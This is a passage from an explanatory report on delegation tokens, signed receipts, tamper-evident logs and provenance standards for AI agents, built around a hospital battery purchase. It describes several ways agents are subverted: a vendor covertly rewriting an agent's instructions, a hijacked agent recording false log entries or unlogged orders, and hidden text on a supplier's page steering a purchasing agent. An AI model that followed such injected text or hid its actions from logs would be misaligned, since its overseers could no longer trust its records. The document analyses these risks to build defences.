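6. The chain is no longer than the scope allows.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

The software needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can run these checks offline. Dalugoda puts the time to check a ten-entry chain at under two milliseconds. But the session identifier has to reach Supplier B separately, which is easier within one company's systems than between a hospital and an outside supplier.

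Working offline also makes it hard to cancel a token. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens and relies on short expiry times, so if the manager called off the purchase at 01:00, Supplier B would still accept the token until 16:00. The checks would also not detect that someone had cut an entry from the end of the chain, because no later signature covers it.

A bigger weakness is that version 0.1 signs every entry with the issuer's key. The signature on entry 2 therefore shows that the issuer recorded the handover, not that the price-search agent accepted it. The price-search company must either send its entry to the hospital for signing or hold a copy of the hospital's key, which would let it forge the manager's authorisation too. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

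HDP doesn't narrow authority either. The token has one set of limits for the whole chain, and only a written summary indicates that the price-search agent's job is to get prices, so Supplier B's software would have no reliable basis for refusing an order from that agent.

HDP lets two people authorise a task in turn, each with a signed token that refers to the previous one. The hospital could use this to keep its rule that different people approve the budget and the purchase.

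### Receipts that cover the operator's instructions

A vendor usually stands between the manager and the purchasing agent and turns her wishes into the agent's instructions. If the instructions differ from her wishes, the main record of what she approved may be the vendor's own. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) is meant to expose such differences. The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard, and its June version expires on 15 December 2026.

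Before the agent starts, the vendor shows the manager the proposed limits and its instructions to the agent. She signs a receipt with her own key. The receipt contains the permitted actions, prohibitions that the vendor can't override, a time window and a hash of the instructions. It then goes into a tamper-evident log. Before every action, the agent must confirm that its current instructions still match the hash.

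Suppose the vendor's instructions on Monday are to choose the cheapest approved battery. Overnight, the vendor makes a commission deal with Supplier B and adds an instruction to prefer that supplier. The hash no longer matches, so the agent must stop and alert the manager.

This works only if the vendor can't interfere with the check. A dishonest vendor could give the old instructions to the checking software and the new ones to the model. The log would still contain the hash that the manager approved, and it wouldn't show what the model received. Nelson suggests, as an option, running the check in protected hardware. The check also wouldn't protect a manager who signs instructions that already favour Supplier B, and it would flag harmless edits, such as adding today's date.

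Unlike HDP, the draft requires authority to narrow with each handover. The purchasing agent can issue a sub-receipt to the price-search agent without going back to the manager, but the sub-receipt must permit strictly less than its parent receipt, keep every prohibition and fit within the same time window. The draft recommends a limit of three handovers. It defines each permitted action as an operation and a resource, so a $12,000 cap doesn't fit naturally into that format.

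As written, the checks on sub-receipts have two gaps. One is that a verifier compares each sub-receipt only with its immediate parent. Suppose a hijacked purchasing agent gives the price-search agent permission to deal with Supplier D, which the manager never approved. If the price-search agent passes this permission to a third agent without using it, the verifier accepts the third agent's receipt because it grants no more than its parent does. Comparing every link back to the manager would fix this.

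The other gap is that the verifier checks the purchasing agent's signature approving a sub-receipt only if the signature is present. Read literally, this rule would let a stranger omit the signature and name the manager's receipt as the parent.

### When someone steals a key

A missing approval of this kind turns out to matter a great deal if a thief gets hold of a key. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared three ways of building a chain across companies in August:

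- Signed linked list: the company running the new agent signs a record that contains the hash of the previous record.
- Merkle-chain variant: the same company signs a record that contains a single hash summarising the whole chain so far.
- Co-signed graph: when work passes between companies, both sign the same statement, which contains the hash of the earlier record and the details of the new one.

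Suppose a thief steals the price-search company's key and wants Supplier B to reserve 4,000 batteries in the hospital's name. With the linked list, the thief takes any hospital record he has seen, computes its hash and signs a new record that gives that hash as its parent. The checks succeed because the hospital never has to sign the handover. The Merkle variant has the same weakness, since the thief can compute the summary himself. With the co-signed graph, he also needs the hospital's signature on this particular handover, which he can't produce.

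| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-search company's | Claim a handover from the hospital | Succeeds | Fails |
| Hospital's | Rewrite a hospital record that the price-search company's record already refers to | Fails | Fails |
| Either company's | Rewrite a run of later records that all belong to that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
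| Both | Forge a handover between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Co-signing takes more computing, but not enough to matter here. For chains five levels deep, the average check took 24.3 microseconds with the linked list, 72.7 with the Merkle variant and 499.2 with the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu also timed 30 complete tasks per condition, with a working language model and tool calls. The model took most of the time, and the average task took 771 milliseconds with no records, 826 with the linked list and 813 with co-signing. Co-signing involves more work than the linked list, so its lower average is probably noise.

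Those tasks ran on one computer. In a separate test across three Amazon data-centre zones, issuing a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds and verifying it took 5.0. Both times exclude the overhead of encrypted connections.

A more serious drawback is that the handover depends on the hospital's signing service. If the service is down at 02:11, the handover fails and nobody searches for prices. But the hospital can refuse a helper it doesn't trust, which it can't do with the linked list.

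Liu and Yu's design also has each company sign a hash of what its agent sends out. If Supplier B quoted $28 and the price-search agent reported $29.50, the signature would show which company released the false figure, but not whether someone had hijacked the agent. The design relies on a trusted list of which key belongs to which company. Without that list, a fraudster could enrol and look like any legitimate company.

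### What an agent's name refers to

A list of companies and keys does not settle what "purchasing agent 4.1" refers to. The agent might start three copies of itself at 02:10, one for each supplier, and shut them down 40 seconds later. The vendor might replace the model on Wednesday and the instructions on Thursday. If an auditor asks on Friday to examine the agent that reserved the batteries, nothing may remain that clearly counts as the same agent.

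This hardly matters for the unpaid invoice, because the supplier only needs to find the hospital. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this kind of link between an action and a human principal "thin identity". They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", which means identifying the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues begin their argument with the limits of holding people liable. Penalties prevent harm only if they fall on someone who could have avoided it, and an agent's owner often can't predict or watch everything it does. The law could instead penalise the agent by taking away money and computing power it needs for its goals. But that works only if the penalty reaches the right agent. They compare a misdirected penalty to always blaming the same one of two identical twins, which will never change the other's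 behaviour if she doesn't care about her sister.

Deterring agents with fines depends on the agents having fairly stable goals and responding to losses. The paper answers the charge of treating software like people by arguing that an agent only has to behave as if it pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything. That position is coherent, but whether fines would deter such agents is an empirical question.

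### Registering agents as companies

As a variation on making software a legal person, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. A public registry would record each A-corp's existence, ownership and public keys. The owner would give the A-corp's secret key to a managing agent, which could then issue narrower permissions to others, such as one to make purchases of up to $100.

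Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's act. If three copies of the purchasing agent reserved batteries and vanished, Supplier B would have dealt with one A-corp, and nobody would have to decide whether the copies were one agent or three.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from self-interest. A managing agent that gave wide permissions to agents with different goals would lose the resources it needed, so it would choose its helpers carefully. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money. Because some people prefer to stay hidden, Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to act through A-corps for significant public actions and businesses to check their credentials.

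An A-corp might owe a supplier more than it could pay, a problem shared by other proposals to make software a legal person. The paper favours limited liability, under which owners generally lose no more than they invested, but notes that courts can already pursue owners who underfund a company and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused trouble. Suppliers could also refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle would not have had that choice.

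Treating every valid permission as conclusive also seems harsh, because it might bind an A-corp to an order that a thief placed with its key. By contrast, the American statute on electronic transactions would let the hospital argue that the order wasn't its act.

Others may worry that A-corps would help a badly behaved AI gather resources, or leave AI agents in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could seize a registered company's assets and governments could tax them, but this is reassuring only while the assets stay within their reach.

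The registry is the most convincing part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the rest. A government could require ordinary companies to register keys for their agents. Supplier B could then trace the 02:11 request to the price-search company without anyone creating companies run by AI.

### Anonymous until someone must be found

A registered agent doesn't have to reveal its principal to everyone it deals with. The hospital has to give a delivery address anyway, but a self-employed pump technician whose agent compares prices on twenty websites may not want all of them to know who she is.

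He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that would keep her name from the websites. Its operators planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, and the authors work for organisations involved in it. It would work as follows:

1. The technician proves her identity, including by a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
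2. The service sends a reference number, without her name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body.
3. The Center links that number to her agent's public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove this to websites, which keep a record of each check but learn neither her name nor the reference number.

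The ministry can match the reference number to her name but doesn't know which agents she runs. The Center knows which agents go with the number but not whose number it is. If her agent defrauds a website, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the number and then order the ministry to identify her. Organisations such as the hospital go through a similar process that uses China's register of businesses.

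China also released seven broader national standards for agents in June, covering how they identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, likens the agents' identities to ID cards.

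The main objection to the anonymous system is that one government controls both halves of the link. He and colleagues concede that only law and procedure keep the halves apart, and that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. They kept the simpler split because the ministry's existing service already works that way. Each body can log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs to audit a whole trace, and neither body would tell the technician about the trace. He and colleagues consider the design defensible only where the courts credibly restrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

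Government agencies can also ask the Center to block a person's agents, and the paper acknowledges that the right of appeal is unsettled. Registration is voluntary under current law, but it will be hard to avoid if most websites start requiring the credential.

A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Someone who passes the identity check once can link any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay a stand-in to register them. And a website that loses $50 to an anonymous agent can't find out whom to sue unless it persuades the authorities to start a trace. He et al. accept this limitation to protect privacy, because if victims could unmask owners, companies that wanted to exploit those owners could too.

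The system is also weak on delegation. Helpers that an agent starts through the same connecting software use its key, so their signatures are identical. If the technician's agent starts five helpers and one makes a fraudulent purchase, a trace would lead to the technician but not to the helper. She would need her own logs to identify which helper did it.

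## Logs that reveal tampering

The technician's own logs might show which of her five helpers made the fraudulent purchase, but a court would have reason to doubt them because she can edit them. Most ordinary logs have this weakness. The hospital's record of the 02:14 order is a line of text on a server the hospital runs, and anyone with administrator access can change the price. Sahu (2026) argues in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that a company whose conduct is in question can likewise rewrite the evidence in the logs it keeps on its agents.

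A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable but doesn't prevent them. Detection works only if someone outside the log-keeper's control has kept a small piece of data to compare the log with.

### A chain of hashes

Suppose the hospital's log has eight entries about the batteries:

```
1  Mon 16:00  manager sets cap of $12,000
2  Mon 16:05  technician asks for 400 batteries by Friday
3  Tue 02:10  purchasing agent hires price-search agent
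4  Tue 02:11  price-search agent asks Supplier B to reserve 400
5  Tue 02:14  order to Supplier B: 400 at $29.50, total $11,800
6  Tue 02:14  Supplier B accepts
7  Thu 10:30  storekeeper counts 400
8  Fri 09:00  invoice arrives for $11,800
```

In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. With invented and shortened hashes, entries 5 and 6 would look like this:

```
5  order to Supplier B: 400 at $29.50, total $11,800   previous: 8e07...
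6  Supplier B accepts                                  previous: 51fa...
```

The value 51fa... is the hash of everything in entry 5, including its link to entry 4. The following Monday, someone at the hospital who wants a smaller bill changes the price in entry 5 to $28. The entry's hash is now, say, c36b..., but entry 6 still contains 51fa..., so a program that checks the links finds that the two hashes don't match.

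The culprit can repair entry 6 by inserting the new hash, but that changes the hash of entry 6, so he also has to alter entry 7, and then entry 8. A computer can do this for a very long log in moments. He gets caught only if someone else already has the original hash of entry 8. That 32-byte hash is enough to check the whole history before it.

Many designs also sign each entry, so anyone who wants to change the log undetected needs the secret key as well. This stops a clerk who can open the log files but doesn't have the key, though a hospital that holds its own key can still change its log undetected.

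### A tree of hashes

A chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check only one entry. To connect the order to the latest hash, Supplier B would have to recompute every link since 02:14. In a busy log, that could be hundreds of thousands of links, and the hospital might have to reveal its dealings with other suppliers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. The hospital hashes each of the eight entries, then hashes the results two at a time until one value, the root, is left:

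```
                      root
               /               \
          H1234                 H5678
         /     \               /     \
      H12       H34         H56       H78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

To prove that the order is in the log, the hospital sends Supplier B three hashes: H6, H78 and H1234. The supplier then makes its own calculation:

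1. It hashes its copy of the order to get H5.
2. It combines H5 with H6 to get H56.
3. It combines H56 with H78 to get H5678.
4. It combines H5678 with H1234 to get the root.

If the result matches the root that the hospital published on Friday, the log contained exactly this order. The supplier learns nothing readable about the other seven entries. If the hospital has since changed the price to $28, H5, H56, H5678 and the root all change, and the root no longer matches Friday's.

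These inclusion proofs stay short because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. Twenty doublings give about a million entries, so a proof for a log that size needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similar proof, called a consistency proof, can show that Friday's log is the unchanged beginning of next month's longer one.

Zhang built a tamper-evident log for agents that run on a person's own computer, and tested it by editing the third of five entries directly in the database. The edit changed the entry's hash, and the entry's inclusion proof failed against the original root.

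The overhead was small. Checking and recording an action took a median of 0.7 milliseconds if it only read data and about 1.3 milliseconds if it changed something. The system handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a hospital's purchasing agent would need. With 10,000 entries, a proof was the expected 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the software loaded every stored hash first. For the same reason, a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. This flaw is in the program rather than in Merkle trees, but because of it nobody has measured the system at a million entries.

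### Missing entries, rewritten logs and divergent copies

A log can pass all these checks and still mislead people.

The simplest problem is an unlogged action. If the agent places a second order at 02:20 and the software never logs it, every link in the chain is still valid. Sahu warns that a chain can support the claim that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but not the claim that the log covers everything the agent did.

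As with HDP's tokens, someone can also cut entries off the end. If the hospital deletes entries 5 to 8, the order disappears, and an outsider can detect this only if they know how many entries there were or what the last hash was.

The owner of the key can even rewrite the whole log. Zhang's system doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the database and build a new tree.

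Finally, the hospital could keep two logs. It might show its auditor one with a $10,000 cap, to blame the vendor for overspending, and show Supplier B another with a $12,000 cap. Each log would be consistent and correctly signed. The auditor and the supplier would discover the trick only if they compared roots, which they have no particular reason to do.

### Timestamps, witnesses and receipts

The remedies for rewritten and divergent logs all involve giving something to an outsider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log on the operator's own systems is tamper-evident, its readers still have to trust the operator.

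The cheapest remedy is an outside timestamp. Every hour, the hospital sends its latest hash to a timestamp service, which adds the time and signs both. The hospital can't pass off a log rewritten on Monday as the one it had on Friday. The timestamps also help check the times in the log, which come from the hospital's own clock. But the service doesn't check what the hash stands for, so the hospital could get timestamps for both of its logs.

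Witnesses can make it harder for a hospital to keep two logs. A witness is an independent party that countersigns each new root after checking that the new log extends the one it signed before. If suppliers and auditors accept only roots with several witnesses' signatures, the hospital has to persuade enough witnesses to sign the roots of both logs.

A transparency service goes further by keeping the log itself. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design for one, known as SCITT. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a standards-track document, so it is no longer a draft. It generalises a system that already records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. For the battery order, it would work like this:

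1. The hospital signs a statement containing the order, or just the order's hash.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must also record in the log.
3. It adds the statement to a log that nobody should be able to reorder or delete from.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

The supplier can check the receipt without contacting the service. If the service showed two people different histories, its signatures would be evidence against it.

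SCITT doesn't make statements true, and the hospital can choose not to register one. Birkholz and colleagues say people should refuse any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This works well for purchases, because a supplier can decline to ship. It is less useful when there is no counterparty to insist on a receipt, such as when an agent deletes a file on the hospital's own server.

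SCITT was designed for software supply chains. According to *Notarized Agents*, as of late May none of the working group's own drafts applied it to agents' tool calls, though Sahu lists several individuals' proposals that use it for agents' records.

Another option is to publish the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes. This avoids relying on one service, but Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *InterSAGE* that transaction delays, fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger limited where their earlier blockchain design could be used. Their new system uses a signed hash chain instead, but they have not yet published performance measurements for it.

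### Keeping the log out of the agent's hands

Outside copies protect log entries only after they are written. A hijacked agent that writes its own entries could record something false, as with the summaries in Dalugoda's token, and the hash chain would preserve the false entry.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates this with an invented case. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and its policy requires each email with an attachment to have prior approval recorded on a separate authorisation server. The agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from a user in the chat window, so an auditor who read only that log would find nothing wrong. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim.

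Proving the claim true is harder, because the auditor must know that no email is missing. The paper's solution is to check the agent's log against a second record, and that record against the log. The second record must be one that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action reaches, such as the gateway's. If a record that would settle the claim is lost, the auditor should call the claim undecidable. The hospital could similarly check its agent's orders against suppliers' invoices and card statements, which might reveal within the month that an order placed at 02:20 was never logged.

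Several designs from 2026 try to keep the agent from controlling the record. In Sahu's action receipts, the software that enforces limits on the agent signs an entry for each action the agent attempts. Anyone with the entries and the right public key can check them offline, which could suit a site with no internet access. Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash of the previous line exactly as stored, including its signature, so checking programs can't disagree because they format the data differently. Commercial Mac software already uses the format. But Sahu doesn't require an outside copy, so someone can still cut off the end of the log or, with the signing key, rewrite it.

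*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the log to a separate machine from the agent, and the agent holds no keys. Its checking tool distinguishes a missing entry number from an altered entry. An administrator could still rewrite the entire log undetected unless someone had saved its latest hash elsewhere.

*HANSARD* (2026) places separate observers on model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes, and delegation. The observers store their keys in protected hardware and number what passes through each channel, so a dropped entry leaves a visible gap in the numbering. They can't number anything that passes through an unmonitored channel.

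*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides the record-keeping among the parties involved. The user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the outside service records what it was asked to do. A shared identifier links these records, and a separate auditing service signs them and registers them with a transparency log. Changes in permission get their own records, so an auditor could work out which cap was in force at 02:14. The document is an Internet-Draft whose May version expired on 19 November, and it describes roles more than a finished format. The design also depends on companies passing along the same identifier, which may be difficult when a hospital deals with dozens of suppliers.

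In *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt and encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it. The encrypted receipt goes into a public log. The owner's encryption key is inside the signed token that the agent presents, so a hijacked agent can't substitute another key and divert the receipts. Someone who steals the service's signing key can't backdate receipts to before the theft, because the owner relies on the time the log recorded, not the time written on the receipt.

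The designs leave different ways to hide the battery order:

| Design | Who records the order | How someone could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu | Software that controls what the agent may do | The hospital cuts off the end of the log or re-signs an edited version |
| *aiAuthZ* | A server away from the agent | An administrator rewrites the log and nobody outside has its latest hash |
| *HANSARD* | Observers at five fixed points | The order leaves through a channel they don't watch |
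| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | The agent and the supplier, separately | Both omit it |
| *Notarized Agents* | The supplier | The supplier issues no receipt |

For purchases, the supplier's record is probably the most valuable. *Notarized Agents* concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, but a supplier that wants to be paid has more reason than most to keep proof of an order. The hospital still needs its own record, because the supplier doesn't know who set the cap.

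### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to have logs, but these designs provide much more than it requires. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitoring the system in operation.

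The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the EU's product-safety laws. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

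The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Buying batteries isn't among them, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the hospital's purchasing agent. It might well cover an agent that screened applicants for the storekeeper's job.

Sahu notes that even where the duty applies, the Act doesn't prescribe a record format that protects against tampering. It also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A company might therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log it can edit.

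*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs fall short for a different reason. They record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures happen because the division of responsibility between people and software was unclear, or because nobody exercised oversight. Recording those failures would require logging much more of what employees do.

### What complete logs expose

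A complete log of the hospital's purchasing would contain its price limits, its suppliers' quotes and the names of its staff. It would also show when the technician started work, how often she corrected the agent, and how long the manager looked at each request. Timestamps could expose a doctor who approves claims without reading them, but an employer could also use them to time every worker's decisions. Logs meant as evidence also reach more people than ordinary logs, because companies keep them for years and hand them to outsiders.

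One reply is to store only hashes. Sahu recommends that receipts contain identifiers, counts and hashes instead of messages or files, and SCITT also allows a service to keep only hashes. The hospital can keep the order in a private database and produce it in a dispute. Prices and staff numbers are easy to guess, so the hospital should add a random number to them before hashing, as with the hidden price cap. It must also keep the original safe, because a hash is of little use without the text to compare it with.

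Hashing the content doesn't hide the pattern of activity. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an observer might compare a transparency log with related databases to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. The order of the manager's approvals could be exposed in the same way, even if the log hid the details of the purchases.

AP2 uses selective disclosure to hide the other approved suppliers. The same technique might let an auditor see the cap and the manager's name while the supplier sees only the order. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends dividing access by role. Auditors would see policy versions, credentials and overrides, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reason, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. This is probably the best protection for the hospital's staff, but it depends on the hospital, which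 runs the log and can decide to read the manager's approval times even if cryptography hides them from a supplier.

Sensitive content can be deleted from a log without breaking the checks that reveal tampering. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and erases it when the retention period ends. The rest of the entry stays, and the chain still passes its checks because the hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted text. The system also logs each erasure as a separate entry. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying that key when deletion is due, though the system doesn't do this yet.

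The hospital would still have to choose the retention period. Zhang gives the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems as six months, but a supplier may have years to sue over an unpaid invoice. If the hospital erased the order after six months, it could still prove that its agent had placed an order at 02:14 and that the system had allowed it, but it might be unable to prove that the price was $29.50.

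## Provenance standards and attestation by machines

A log that still contains the price of $29.50 shows what the agent ordered but not how it arrived at the order. The hospital may also want to know what the agent had read by 02:14, or whether the server was really running purchasing agent 4.1. A provenance record describes where something came from and which steps produced it. An attestation is a signed statement by a machine or build system about what it was running or did. Either can describe a process in detail without naming anyone responsible for the result.

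### The battery order as a graph

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a recommendation of the web standards body W3C, sets out a general vocabulary for provenance. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a box of batteries. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's activity. In PROV, an agent can therefore be a person, an organisation or running software.

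In these terms, the battery order is an entity, and the purchase that generated it at 02:14 is an activity. The purchase used another entity, Supplier B's quote. The purchasing software carried out the purchase, following a plan made up of the technician's instruction and the manager's caps. The software acted on behalf of the manager, who acted on behalf of the hospital. In slightly simplified PROV notation:

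```
wasGeneratedBy(order, purchase, Tue 02:14)
used(purchase, quote-from-B)
wasAssociatedWith(purchase, purchasing-agent, instruction-and-caps)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing-agent, manager, purchase)
actedOnBehalfOf(manager, hospital, purchase)
```

The word "purchase" at the end of the last two lines limits the delegation to this one activity, so the graph doesn't make the manager responsible for everything else the software does.

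A PROV record can name someone who answers for the order, because whoever an agent acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In Moreau and Missier's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears. PROV also allows a record to state that an activity followed a plan without identifying any agent, and doesn't require a record to indicate whether "purchasing-svc" is a person or a program. The hospital could therefore produce a valid graph with no human in it.

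The graph can also be vague about what influenced the order. PROV distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. For example, the agent may read three quotes and act on only one. If the agent runs on a language model, it can be hard to tell which text influenced the order.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that the system keep two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from, and check both each time an agent tries to use a tool. If Supplier B's product page contains hidden text telling the agent to choose Supplier B, the authority graph still leads correctly from the manager to the agent. The information graph, however, shows that the agent also read text written by a supplier, who has no right to direct the hospital's spending.

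PROV lets the hospital and the supplier each publish an account of the order under their own name. But PROV is only a vocabulary, so a dishonest hospital could use it to describe a purchase that never happened. The people who secure software supply chains have done more to make provenance hard to fake.

### How the agent's software was built

The vendor's programmers wrote the purchasing agent's source code. A build platform, a service that turns source code into finished software, then produced the package that the hospital installed. If someone tampered with the package before the hospital installed it, every order the agent placed would be suspect.

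The in-toto project defines a common format for statements about software. A simplified statement about the hospital's agent might look like this:

```
subject         purchasing-agent-4.1, SHA-256 hash 3f9a...
predicate type  SLSA build provenance
predicate
  source        vendor's code repository, release 4.1
  builder       vendor's hosted build platform
```

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a statement purely by its hash, so renaming the package makes no difference.

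SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification for supply-chain security, grades how much protection such provenance offers. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though perhaps unsigned | Against honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
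| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

Many projects sign through Sigstore, a service that spares them from guarding a secret key for years. Sigstore works roughly as follows:

1. The signer creates a new key pair and proves its identity with a token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. The identity may be a person's email address or an automated workflow.
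2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the identity to the new public key.
3. The signer signs the package and discards the secret key.
4. The package's hash, the signature and the certificate go into a public transparency log, whose timestamp helps show that the certificate was still valid at the time of signing.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature normally guarantees that the signer logged in with the stated identity at the time of signing. It doesn't guarantee that the account was uncompromised, that the signer should have signed, or that the software is good. Sigstore advises people to monitor its log for unexpected uses of their identity.

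### What a build attestation leaves out

A valid attestation from a level 3 platform is good evidence that the platform built this package from this source code. The attestation is only as reliable as the platform. In the words of an older version of SLSA's provenance format, "there is no option but to trust the builder". A build level does not show that anyone read the code. The current SLSA specification lists other things that a build level does not show: whether the programmers followed secure practices, whether the vendor is honest, and how the software's dependencies were built.

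That omission is partly deliberate. One of SLSA's principles is "Trust code, not individuals", because people make mistakes, lose their passwords and occasionally act maliciously, whereas anyone with access to the code can analyse it. This makes sense as a defence against tampering, but a build attestation therefore identifies a platform and a repository, not a person who answers for the software, and it may not identify the company either. SignPath, which sells code-signing services, points out that SLSA attestations contain no explicit publisher information and recommends a separate code signature for commercial software. The hospital would need that signature to show that the vendor had released version 4.1 as its own.

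At level 4, the highest level of SLSA's newer source track, two trusted persons must agree to every change to the protected code, and SLSA's *Source* requirements define a trusted person as a human. Copilot could not be one of the two, even if GitHub's settings allowed its approval to count. The system must show reviewers clearly what a change would do, and their approval must cover the final version. But an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a standing exception to merge changes without two-person review. The examples are narrow, such as a program that moves code between repositories, but the rule doesn't limit exceptions to them.

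Level 4 comes closest to a certification signature, because the organisation can look up who approved a change and ask them about it. Like the kernel's sign-off line, the record can't prove that either person read the code.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes web development tools. They uploaded 84 files within six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These were the first malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, to carry valid SLSA provenance. The malware, a worm, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

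SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attackers did it:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the trusted project's permissions.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release workflow also drew on.
3. When the release workflow loaded the planted files, the attackers' code took an identity token from the machine's memory. With the token they could publish directly to npm and sign through Sigstore.

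The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the platform that ran it, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. This resembles the autopen, because the usual machine put the usual mark on packages the maintainers had not meant to release.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, so the SLSA project disputes several reports that the packages had level 3 attestations. It says a level 3 platform would have kept one build from poisoning another's cache. The project has an interest in showing that its highest level would have worked, but the isolation rules it cites were already in the specification. It also admits that once hostile code is running inside a trusted workflow, no later check of the attestation can fix the problem. Level 3 can also shift trust to another party. Projects on GitHub currently reach it by using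 a shared workflow, so they depend on whoever controls that workflow.

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught them within minutes. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run failed. An independent party could also have exposed the attack by building the same source code on separate machines and comparing the results, provided that the build normally produces identical files each time.

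### Photographs that lose their credentials

C2PA, an industry coalition, applies similar ideas to photographs, video and other media through a standard called Content Credentials. Suppose the hospital's storekeeper photographs the battery boxes when they arrive. The camera app could attach a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about how and when it created the picture. If someone later edited the picture with software that supports the standard, that software could add another manifest.

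C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the identity of whoever holds the signing key. C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and timestamp authorities, and a programme for checking that they conform to the standard. The signer here might be the company behind the camera app. Its signature would help show that the app produced the picture and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the boxes contained batteries or that the storekeeper had counted them.

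Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* specification defines an optional extension that lets a named individual or organisation sign for specific statements in the manifest, separately from the tool's own signature. The storekeeper could sign for the time and place of the photograph without vouching for an automatic caption such as "400 batteries". Of the media and software standards discussed so far, this one shows most clearly who vouches for which statement. Without the extension, the manifest may name only a company or a device.

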